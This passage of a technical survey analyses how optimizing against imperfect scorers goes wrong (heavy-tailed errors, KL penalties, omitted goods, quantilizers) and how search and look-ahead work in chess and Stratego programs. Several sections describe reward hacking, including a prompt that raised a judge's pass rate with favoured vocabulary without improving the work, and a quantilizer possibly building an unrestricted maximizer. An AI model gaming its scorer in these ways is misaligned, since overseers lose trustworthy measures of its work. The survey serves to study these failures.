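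Keeping a policy close to its baseline in KL divergence, the usual safeguard, also fails when scores have heavy tails. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, so that one answer in $10^{18}$ scores above a million. A policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 tries raises its average score by at least 10, while its KL divergence from the baseline is only about 0.0003 nats. Its true value hardly changes, because 99,999 answers in 100,000 still come from the baseline distribution. Raising the threshold and giving such answers proportionally less often brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero without reducing the gain in score. With a Gaussian tail, the same gain requires a divergence of about $5t$ nats, which soon becomes prohibitive as $t$ grows.

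Real scorers may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary generated text looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. If a policy produced the best of these strings 1% of the time, it would move 13.35 nats from its baseline, further than best-of-60,000, and gain less than 0.03 in score. These results are good evidence against heavy tails in those two models but weaker evidence about other scorers, and the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings.

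### Errors that go with low worth

The reassuring result for light tails requires the error to be independent of worth, and unbiased scores are not enough. In an example from the same paper, worth is standard normal. The scorer is exact for options worth more than 1 or less than −1, and adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for the rest. The scores are unbiased at every level of worth, but very high scores come almost entirely from the middling options, because an error of 6 is far more common than a true worth of 6. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting worth of the selected option as 0, but it is actually 1, because the middling options closest to 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score. With either limit, harder selection stops finding the options worth more than 1, even though the scorer rates them all correctly.

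Search does outright harm when the error is largest for bad options. Keep the variance of worth at 1, let the error have variance 4, and give the two a correlation of −0.75. The scores again have variance 2, but now

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S=s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}\,s = -\frac{s}{4}.$$

The best of 100 options scores 3.55, as before, but has a true value of −0.89. The best of 10,000 scores 5.45 and has a true value of −1.36. An engineer who saw only the scores couldn't distinguish this scorer from the harmless one.

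A scorer this bad would fail a simple check, because its scores and the true worths disagree even on ordinary answers. A more troublesome scorer agrees with true worth on ordinary answers but not on the highest-scoring ones. For instance, a reward model that favours detail may be right until the answers start to contain padding. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true quality fall under optimization, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

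### Goods the score leaves out

Better measurement doesn't help if the score omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a score that measures some goods perfectly and ignores the rest. Its example is a content recommender. People care equally about its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the score includes only the first two. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100.

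Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. It then gives up diversity and well-being, which the score omits, to increase revenue and engagement, which the score measures, changing both values in each pair equally. The total first rises, reaching 20 when all four values are 5. The score is then 10, but the system can raise it to 14.1 by reducing diversity and well-being to zero. The total is then also 14.1, below the initial 16.

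The general theorem rests on several assumptions:

- People value more of every good, and every good uses up a limited resource.
- The system eventually pushes its score as high as it can go.
- Any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted good can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the system ends up at or below any given level of utility if the lowest possible level of an omitted good is low enough. The third condition holds, with some technical provisos, whenever each good has diminishing returns to the resources it uses.

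The argument depends on scarcity. A good that the score omits is safe if the system can't affect it, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if all omitted goods are held constant, every gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. They also prove that small improvements are safe if the score covers the goods that matter most at the margin and the system wastes nothing. People could then keep revising the score as conditions change, as long as the system doesn't change the world faster than they can respond.

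*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how much information an objective contains. A sufficiently capable maximizer does worse than an uninformed policy unless its score conveys an astronomical number of bits about what people want. Yet for any number of bits, some score helps an agent whose capabilities are limited enough. Both results concern extreme optimization, and neither quantifies the point at which optimization becomes excessive.

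### When true worth rises and then falls

Best-of-$N$ allows a more exact treatment. Let $r(u)$ be the true worth of the answer at percentile $u$ of the score ranking, with $u$ running from 0 to 1. With the density $Nu^{N-1}$ from the KL calculation, the selected answer's expected worth is

$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem about the shape of this curve for best-of-$N$ and other methods in which more selection steadily shifts probability towards higher scores. According to the theorem, if true worth is bounded, then $f$ must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They classify each case by whether $r$ is rising or falling at the bottom and the top of the ranking.

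The theorem needs one more condition. Take

$$r(u) = 1 + u - 2u^{20} + 3u^{1000},$$

which is bounded, positive and rising at both ends. By the published classification, more selection should always help. In fact expected worth rises from 1.41 at $N=1$ to 1.50 at $N=3$, falls to 0.60 at $N=100$, and is back up to 1.54 at $N=1{,}000$. The trouble is that $r$ itself changes direction twice.

The conclusion does hold if $r$ changes direction at most once. Integrating by parts and differentiating gives

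$$f'(N) = \int_0^1 r'(u)\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{u}\Big)\,u^N\,du.$$

Suppose $r$ rises up to percentile $c$ and falls beyond it. Dividing the integral by $c^N$ replaces $u^N$ with $(u/c)^N$ and doesn't change the integral's sign. As $N$ grows, this factor shrinks for $u$ below $c$, where the integrand is positive, and grows for $u$ above $c$, where the integrand is negative. The scaled integral therefore falls steadily and can cross zero only once, so expected worth rises and then falls, unless it is already falling at $N=1$.

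For example, let $r(u)=u-u^{20}$, so that worth rises until about the 85th percentile of score and then falls to zero at the top. On average, a single draw is worth 0.45, the highest-scoring of four or five draws is worth 0.63, and the highest-scoring of 100 is worth only 0.16.

So true worth does not always rise and then fall with more search. In the Gaussian example, $r$ rises all the way to the top, and more search always helps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an even simpler case, a scorer that adds the same constant to every answer and so never changes the ranking. Each prompt also has its own $r$, and an average of curves with one peak each can have several peaks. Khalaf and colleagues need a sample of answers with known true worth to find the best $N$. They used such a sample to calibrate selection in experiments with trained reward models.

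### Training against the same scores

None of these results requires the search to happen when the system acts, since training for high scores also selects by score. For a network with parameters $\phi$,

$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,S\big(f_\phi(x);x\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\max_{a} S(a;x).$$

The left side is the best average score that training can reach, and the right side is the average that exhaustive search would get. They are equal if the network can represent the top-scoring action in every situation. A policy that reaches this score makes the same choices as the search, including the same mistakes, without comparing actions when it acts.

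A less extreme policy shows the same effect. Under a KL penalty, the ideal trained policy reweights its old answers by $e^{S/\beta}$, just as the agent that drew its plans from habit did. In the Gaussian example this factor raises average worth by $1/\beta$ and average error by $1/\beta$. If training continues until the average score is 3.55, the answers are worth 1.77, exactly as with best-of-100. In general,

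$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(V,S),$$

so weakening the penalty helps for as long as score and worth rise together among the answers the policy *currently* gives. Their correlation among the original model's answers doesn't settle the matter. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a related comparison, between ideal policies trained on a proxy and on the true reward, to explain why training hard on a proxy often leads to severe reward hacking.

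A search can exploit an error that occurs in only one situation, whereas training chooses parameters by their average score over many situations. Suppose a network has a habit that it applies in all 10,000 training situations. If the scorer's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01. But if the scorer overrates long answers by 0.1 everywhere, a habit of writing long answers is still overrated by 0.1 on average. A network of limited capacity will therefore tend to learn the scorer's general weaknesses and miss many one-off errors. A larger network can learn more of the one-off errors, though these may not carry over to new situations.

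A network also can't learn an exploit that never appears in training. Wahi distinguishes what a policy can represent from what an optimizer finds. This can favour either method. Suppose one answer in a million triggers a bug in the scorer. Best-of-100 will include such an answer about once in 10,000 uses. Training that samples ten million answers will include about ten, and if the reward is large enough, the policy may learn to use the exploit regularly.

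Selection for errors need not involve the network's parameters. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on a judge's test of written rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Developers who train several models and keep the one with the best validation score also select for luck, which inflates the winning score. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses this inflation when all the candidates are evaluated on the same test data.

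### Limited maximization

If extreme selection is the problem, an agent could select less strongly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) formalized this idea as the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction $q$ in proportion to their base probabilities.

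No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. For any cost $c(a)\ge 0$, including costs that nobody thought to put in the score, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(a)].$$

Choosing from the top 1% can thus do at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as acting on the base distribution. Unlike the results on heavy tails, this bound holds however the errors are distributed, but it requires the base distribution to be fairly safe already.

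Best-of-$N$ has a similar guarantee, because its density $Nu^{N-1}$ never exceeds $N$. But a quantilizer achieves a higher expected score with the same limit on risk, and Taylor proved that no other strategy with that limit can do better. With a limit of 100, best-of-100 picks an answer at the 99th percentile on average, and a quantilizer picks one at the 99.5th. In the Gaussian example, their choices are worth 1.77 and 1.88 respectively.

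Quantilizing limits capability. If people would solve a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will solve it at most once in 10,000. Making success likely would take a $q$ of around one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow expected harm up to a million times the baseline. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares $q$ to a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning.

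Long tasks make the trade-off worse. An agent that chooses from the better half of its options at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely. Ranking whole plans avoids this multiplication but requires a safe distribution over whole plans. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

The case for quantilizing also depends on what the score might be missing. *when to use quantilization* compares three possibilities:

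- If the hidden effects of an action can be very bad but never good, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, although the best $q$ may turn out to be 1, which is plain imitation.
- If hidden losses have a limit, maximizing may do better.
- If hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee. People's actions may do great hidden harm that even greater hidden benefits outweigh, and any change in how often an agent takes each action could keep the harm and lose the benefits.

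An agent that aims only for a good enough result might also get around its own limit by building a maximizer. MIRI answers that a quantilizer would seldom do this if the base distribution makes it very unlikely. *Embedded Agency* counters that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its limit when it modifies itself or builds new agents.

Other proposals restrict selection where the scorer is expected to be wrong. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-$N$, and its theory assumes that the scorer errs only on features outside the familiar range. The theory therefore doesn't cover errors on familiar answers, such as a general preference for length. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes instead that score and true reward correlate under the baseline policy. It proves that a policy's improvement in true reward is at least its gain in score minus a penalty for departing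 from the baseline. Maximizing this lower bound prevents reward hacking, but it can also rule out every improvement, even when another policy would do better on both score and true reward.

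## Game-playing systems tested with and without search

In a program like AlphaZero, the neural network can play without the tree search, so researchers can switch the search off and measure what it was adding. They usually measure playing strength in Elo points. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score, on average,

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 100 points means scoring about 64%, and a lead of 400 means scoring about 91%.

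### Chess engines without their search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a chess tournament that included three versions of AlphaZero and three of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design. Each pair of players played 400 games.

| Version | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1777 | 2292 |
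| Value network only | 1992 | 2418 |
| Tree search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 2858 |

The ratings imply that AlphaZero with search would score about 98% against its policy alone, and Leela about 96%. AlphaZero took 4.5 milliseconds to choose a move with its policy alone and 293 milliseconds with tree search.

The "value network only" versions use a very shallow explicit search, although Ruoss and colleagues count them as playing without search. A value network only evaluates positions and can't propose a move, so the program has to try every legal move, evaluate each resulting position and take the best. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes this way of playing as emulating a search of depth one.

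AlphaZero's total gain of 693 points therefore splits into 215 for comparing moves one step ahead and 478 for looking further. For Leela, the figures are 126 and 440. The split is rough because the policy and the value network learn from different targets, and one may have learned its task better than the other. Switching off the tree search also leaves in place any look-ahead inside the network, and researchers have found some evidence of such look-ahead in Leela's network.

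### A transformer trained on a search engine's judgments

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of a search-based chess engine's skill a neural network could learn. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves, which would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the scores.

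The transformer reached a rating of 2299 in the tournament, about level with Leela's policy and 412 points below the Stockfish setup that produced its training data. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data. It solved 95.4% of chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search, although AlphaZero was 171 points stronger in actual games.

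This transformer isn't a pure amortized policy either, because it predicts a score for every legal move and the program plays the move with the highest score. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly. These were 252 points weaker than networks that scored moves when both were trained on the same number of examples, and 492 points weaker when both were trained on the same games, which contain about 30 times as many scored moves as best moves. Even the 252-point gap doesn't isolate the benefit of comparing moves, because a label that names only the best move omits how good the others were. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that this missing information explains most of the gap.

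On Lichess, the large transformer earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- People tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on. The transformer sometimes failed to finish a won game, because many moves scored close to 100% and it could wander from one winning plan to another.
- Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale.
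- The transformer makes occasional tactical blunders, which programs may punish more reliably than people do.

The blunders matter most for the comparison with search, since an engine avoids them by looking a few moves ahead. The "searchless" player also had trouble finishing games, and it relied on Stockfish's search to finish those it was winning. When the transformer's top five moves all scored above 99%, the program checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish also rated them as winning, played the one Stockfish ranked highest.

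Ruoss and colleagues call an online rating of 2895 grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid that label in *Beyond Search-Imitation* because online ratings are much higher than ratings from in-person games, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

The approach also did worse in unfamiliar positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, the rating of a 9-million-parameter version of the transformer fell from 2054 to 1539. One would expect such a drop from a system that relies on learned judgments, but Ruoss and colleagues didn't test whether a deeper search would have recovered the loss.

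### How a policy inherits what search found

The networks in AlphaZero and Leela owe much of their strength to earlier searches, through the loop of expert iteration. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, Leela's policy learns to match how often the search visited each move in the program's games against itself. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$ in position $s$, the target and the loss are

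$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)},\qquad L=-\sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi_\phi(a\mid s).$$

Suppose the policy gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that the sacrifice works and spends 360 of its 600 simulations on it. Training then raises the policy's probability for the move towards 60%. The next search starts from that higher probability and can spend its simulations on what happens after the sacrifice. After many rounds, the policy plays moves without search that it originally needed search to find.

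The policy can learn the search's mistakes in the same way. If the value network overrates reckless attacks, the search visits them too often and the policy is trained to give them high probability. Reckless attacks lose in chess, so the results of later games should correct many of these errors.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela had played using 600 search steps per move. Without search, the network's policy reached 2374 on a rating scale that sets the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues at 2299. It used about one fifty-sixth of that transformer's computation because it evaluates each position only once. Scoring every legal move with the same network raised the rating to 2466, close to the 2470 of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, although ratings from separate tournaments are only roughly comparable.

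But better policies haven't made search redundant. When the Leela team put this network into the full engine, the engine gained over 100 points and later beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

Miłosz and colleagues argue that copying a search is not quite the right way to train a network to play without one. Visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search. The training games also come from a stronger player, so they contain few of the positions the network gets into when it plays without search. They therefore trained Leela's network further by having it play itself without search. The best version gained about 17 points, though some of that gain is probably luck, because they picked it from many versions.

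Long forced wins remained difficult. Before the extra training, the network solved 99.9% of puzzles that required checkmate in one move but only 58% of those that required it in five. If each of the five moves had been as easy as a mate in one, it would have solved 99.7% of the mate-in-five puzzles. The extra training improved accuracy on the deeper mates, from 77% to 81% for mate in four.

Miłosz and colleagues also trained a copy of the network on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on a large test set of puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it became 258 Elo points weaker at chess. Puzzle accuracy had been a reasonable measure of skill, but it stopped being one once they trained a network to maximize it.

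### Search around a language model, and inside it

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on board games written as text. Given a chess position, the model lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning for each. The baseline plays the move with the best estimate, so it also compares moves. It reached a rating of about 2923.

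Adding Monte Carlo tree search raised the rating to 2988 with 100 simulations, 3131 with 500 and 3209 with 2,000. Beyond the first 100 simulations, each doubling added about 50 points on average. Schultz and colleagues estimated these ratings by fitting their tournament results to published ratings for Stockfish in fast games, which the language model is too slow to play. In the tournament's own ratings, the gain from 2,000 simulations was 340 points.

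Schultz and colleagues then trained the model to carry out a search itself. They used Stockfish's scores to build small trees of chess positions, up to three moves deep, and wrote out each tree as text, one branch at a time. The text lists the most promising moves, gives the position after the first of them, lists the opponent's best replies, and continues to the chosen depth. It then goes back up the tree, gives each move the value of the position after the opponent's best reply, and ends with the final choice of move. The team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 40% search text and 60% earlier training data.

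The resulting model writes the entire search tree in a single response, without help from an outside program. The prompt sets the tree's depth and breadth, and the model's tree matched both in 99.6% of about 6,000 test positions. Its rating rose with the size of the tree. In one published example, the model initially ranks the wrong move first, but its search then finds the only winning move.

Unlike AlphaZero's policy, which learns which moves a search preferred, this model learns how to search. It therefore counts as explicit search, even though it acquired that ability through training.

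### When search adds little or does harm

How much search helps depends on the scorer that guides it. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small chess networks on 100,000 games. The policy alone had a rating of 1467, and adding tree search with 100 simulations gave 1469. In a related test, accuracy stopped improving after about 50 simulations, which Ye and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors from the value network. That network was poor; choosing moves by its estimates alone gave a rating of 1078.

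The same researchers also trained a network to predict the next few moves and positions along with the move to play. It reached a rating of 1995 without a tree search. Part of its advantage may come from its training examples, which each included Stockfish's expected continuation as well as its preferred move.

Good search can partly make up for a crude method of scoring positions. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) studied Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Their program scored 81.9% against a copy that scored positions by counting only pieces and visible squares, but that copy scored 55.0% against an earlier program with a weaker search method.

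In Stratego, search made a strong player worse when it was not constrained to stay close to the original policy. Each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that beat the most decorated human player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Before each move, a network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The program then plays out candidate moves on the predicted boards, using its own policy for both sides, and averages the value network's estimates of the resulting positions. It shifts the policy towards moves with high estimates, subject to a KL penalty for departing from the original policy.

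| How Ataraxos chose its moves | Elo |
|---|---|
| Policy only | 2095 |
| Search with a KL penalty of 0.05 | 2160 |
| Search with a KL penalty of 0.02 | 2218 |
| Search with no KL penalty towards the policy | 1733 |

Search added 123 points with the right KL penalty, but without the penalty the program played 362 points worse than with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search overfitted to quirks of the policy that other opponents don't share. It gave too high a score to moves that work only against an opponent with those quirks. This is the value error described in the previous sections, occurring in a working system, and the KL penalty is the remedy. Playing too predictably may also have hurt the program, since Stratego rewards bluffing.

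Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, also adjusted the policy during play, by training it further. This often improved play substantially. They proved that, with suitable regularization, the extra training can do only limited damage to the original strategy.

### Exact rules, clear winners and cheap simulation

Games suit search unusually well because the program has an exact model of what each move does, the rules determine who won, and simulating another line of play takes almost no computation. Researchers have relaxed the first condition more than the others.

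Schultz and colleagues ran their tree search in chess without a game engine, using the language model itself to work out the legal moves and the position after each one. The model updated the board correctly 99.6% of the time, even on randomly generated positions unlike those in real games. But it had learned the rules from a huge number of examples that followed them exactly. For the board game Hex, the model's training in tracking positions was inadequate, so the researchers had to use a game engine.

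Search can work in games with chance and hidden information if the program can simulate them. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to play Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game in which a run takes hundreds of decisions and depends heavily on luck. At the highest standard difficulty, the policies won 62 to 77% of runs, depending on the character. Adding search in the hardest fights raised this to 68 to 80%, a gain of about 3 to 6 percentage points for each character. The search drew new random outcomes instead of reading the hidden ones, but the system ran on the game's own code, so its simulations followed the real rules. These gains provide little evidence about whether search helps with longer-range planning, such as choosing a card whose value appears only many fights later.

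Speed was also essential for Ataraxos, whose simulator runs millions of board updates per second. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to extend to many strategic problems where people can build fast, accurate simulators. A company can't replay a real negotiation a thousand times to find the best opening offer, and a simulated negotiation is only as accurate as its model of the other side.

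The feature of games that matters most for the exploitation of errors is a clear winner. A chess search that reaches checkmate doesn't need the value network's estimate, and the network was trained on millions of games with undisputed results. Schultz and colleagues say that how to design good value functions for general conversation, where no rule determines which answer was best, is still an open question.

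## Planning inside game-playing networks

Switching off a program's tree search shows how well its network plays alone, but not how it chooses a move. A chess network that sacrifices a knight may have represented the checkmate that follows, or it may have learned that sacrifices near an exposed king tend to work. Both would produce the same move, so researchers tell them apart by examining the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes from the position to produce a move. Much of this work concerns two networks, one that plays chess and one that solves the puzzle game Sokoban.

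### How to test for planning

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. If a probe can predict the move that the network will play two turns from now, the activations contain information about that move. But the probe itself may be computing the move, so researchers compare its results with those of the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights or on the board position alone.

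A network can also hold information without using it. *Activation patching* tests whether the network uses what it holds. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered version in which a different move is best. They then run it on the original again, overwriting one activation with its value from the altered version. If the original position's best move becomes much less likely, the network was relying on something stored in that activation.

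*Ablation* is a blunter method in which the researchers set an activation or a connection to zero and measure how much worse the network performs. This can harm a network for reasons unrelated to planning, so they also remove comparable parts as a control.

The chess experiments measure these effects in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct move. A drop of 1.5 in log odds lowers a probability of 50% to 18%.

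### Look-ahead in Leela's chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) applied all three methods to the policy network of Leela Chess Zero. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called *attention heads* pass information between squares. Given this layout, the square where a piece will land was a natural place to look for a future move.

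Leela may not look ahead in every position, so Jenner and colleagues selected positions in which it probably would. They began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solves but a far smaller network finds hard. In one, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

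They used the small network again to choose the altered positions for patching. For each puzzle they tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn. They kept a change only if Leela no longer rated the original solution as a good move and the small network's evaluation barely changed. Simple features that both networks detect should therefore have little influence on the results.

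Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched every other square except the altered square and the first move's landing square, which obviously matter. Among these other squares, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%. So in the example, Leela's choice of knight to g6 depends heavily on the information stored for h4, where the rook will land two turns later.

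Jenner and colleagues also found part of the route this information takes. One attention head in layer 12 often connects the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 connections, one for each pair of squares. Cutting the connection between those two squares reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together.

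Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. The researchers counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continue past the third move, they took the heads for the piece that makes that move and stopped them from carrying information away from its landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, so Leela apparently uses information about what the piece can do once it arrives.

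A probe given the landing square of the first move identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same probe on a network with random weights was 15% accurate.

The way the puzzles were selected limits how far these numbers generalize. Leela had to solve every puzzle, and the opponent's reply had to be fairly obvious, since the third move would otherwise have been hard to predict. The reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. This is usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square, and in those the special connection in layer 12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. The experiments are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in sharp tactical positions, but they provide little evidence about how often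 it does so in an ordinary game.

They also follow only one line of play at a time. Explicit search requires comparing options, which Jenner and colleagues didn't test for.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied both questions with the same network. Probes could detect the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' turns, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. Accuracy for the seventh was low and only somewhat better than on a random network.

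Later moves matter most in positions where two moves in a row land on the same square, as in a sacrifice and capture, and the next move lands on a different square. The head in layer 12 responds to this pattern whether it occurs in the first three moves or two moves later, which suggests that the network can reuse one mechanism at different distances. But this head matters most when checkmate is coming and a different one matters more when it isn't, whereas a general planner would have less need for such specialized heads.

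To study alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela plays about half the time. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other. So Leela's choice between the two first moves depends on the later moves in each line. When both lines fit the pattern that the layer 12 head responds to, the head carries information back along each line separately.

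This is the best evidence that the network does something like a search, but it has a simpler explanation. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so anything that lowers the probability of B automatically raises that of A. The experiment shows that Leela follows two lines at once, but not that it then compares them, unless the final conversion of scores into probabilities counts as a comparison. Cruz adds that the results can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

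### Solutions that the last layer discards

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* documents this in the chess network Leela with the *logit lens*, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. The researchers switch off everything the later layers would add and pass the result to the network's policy output. Leela's choices improve with depth, most sharply at the end, where its rating rises from 1670 at the second-to-last layer to 2268 for the complete network.

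In 8,648 hard puzzles, the right move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. In one puzzle, White can give up the queen on c8 and then checkmate on the back rank. The second-to-last layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 54%. The last layer reduces this to 29% and gives 64% to a different queen move, which loses.

The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of these "forgotten" puzzles, and in 68% the network chooses a quiet move that neither captures nor gives check. Almost half end in checkmate. The researchers repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues and found the look-ahead largely intact. The third move's landing square still had an unusually large effect, and probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solves.

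If look-ahead works, something later in the network must override its result. The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play. Using an old version of Stockfish with hand-written rules for judging king safety and threats, they found that Leela's early and middle layers favour attacking moves, while its late layers favour safe ones. They computed how the activations would have to change for the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and shifted the next-to-last layer's activations in that direction, a technique called *steering*. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the size of the shift.

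The steering result is good evidence that caution causes many of the errors, but some of the gain probably has another source. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%. It also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no discarded solution to recover. Steering makes the network play more boldly, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. For the same reason, the attacking middle layers may sometimes have found the right move without looking ahead. In forgotten puzzles with signs of look-ahead, and with the right move still on top one layer before the end, cutting the special connection in layer 12 displaced that move 30% of the time. Cutting a second connection as well raised this to 44%. Look-ahead can also work through other connections, so these figures are minimums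 for how often the move depended on it.

The gain of nearly 600 rating points suggests that the last layer's caution is useful on average. The training objective did not reward the mistakes, either. When the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93% of its visits on the right move. Such positions probably never came up in training, and the network applied a habit from ordinary games to positions where that habit fails.

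### A policy that doesn't maximize its own network's value

The same network has a value output, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the policy prefers. A program that compared the value estimates after both moves would nearly always choose correctly. The policy therefore isn't simply maximizing the network's learned value.

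The 97.0%, however, comes from comparing the positions after each move, which requires running the network again on each of them. In the puzzle position itself, the value output is no better a guide than the policy. It gives an average winning chance of 21.6%, and higher chances of both a draw and a loss, so the network does not already rate the position as won when the policy misses the winning move. The average rises to 75.6% only after the right move.

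A short calculation shows what the value output is estimating. Let $V(s_m)$ be the player's estimated chance of winning after move $m$, and $\pi(m\mid s)$ the policy's probability for that move in position $s$. If the player chose moves according to the policy, the chance of winning from $s$ would be

$$\hat V(s)=\sum_m \pi(m\mid s)\,V(s_m).$$

On the forgotten puzzles this comes to 23.0%, close to the network's direct estimate of 21.6%. If the estimate assumed the best available move, it would average at least 75.6%. The value output is closer to a forecast of how the game will go, given the moves the network tends to play, than to a goal that the policy pursues.

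This affects how much pressure the network puts on errors in its learned values. A habit of avoiding risky moves costs Leela some wins when the risky move is right. The same habit should also make it pass over risky moves that its value output overrates. Adding a search gradually removes the influence of the habit, as the share of forgotten puzzles that Leela solves shows:

| Positions the search may examine | Normal policy | Policy read one layer before the end |
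|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

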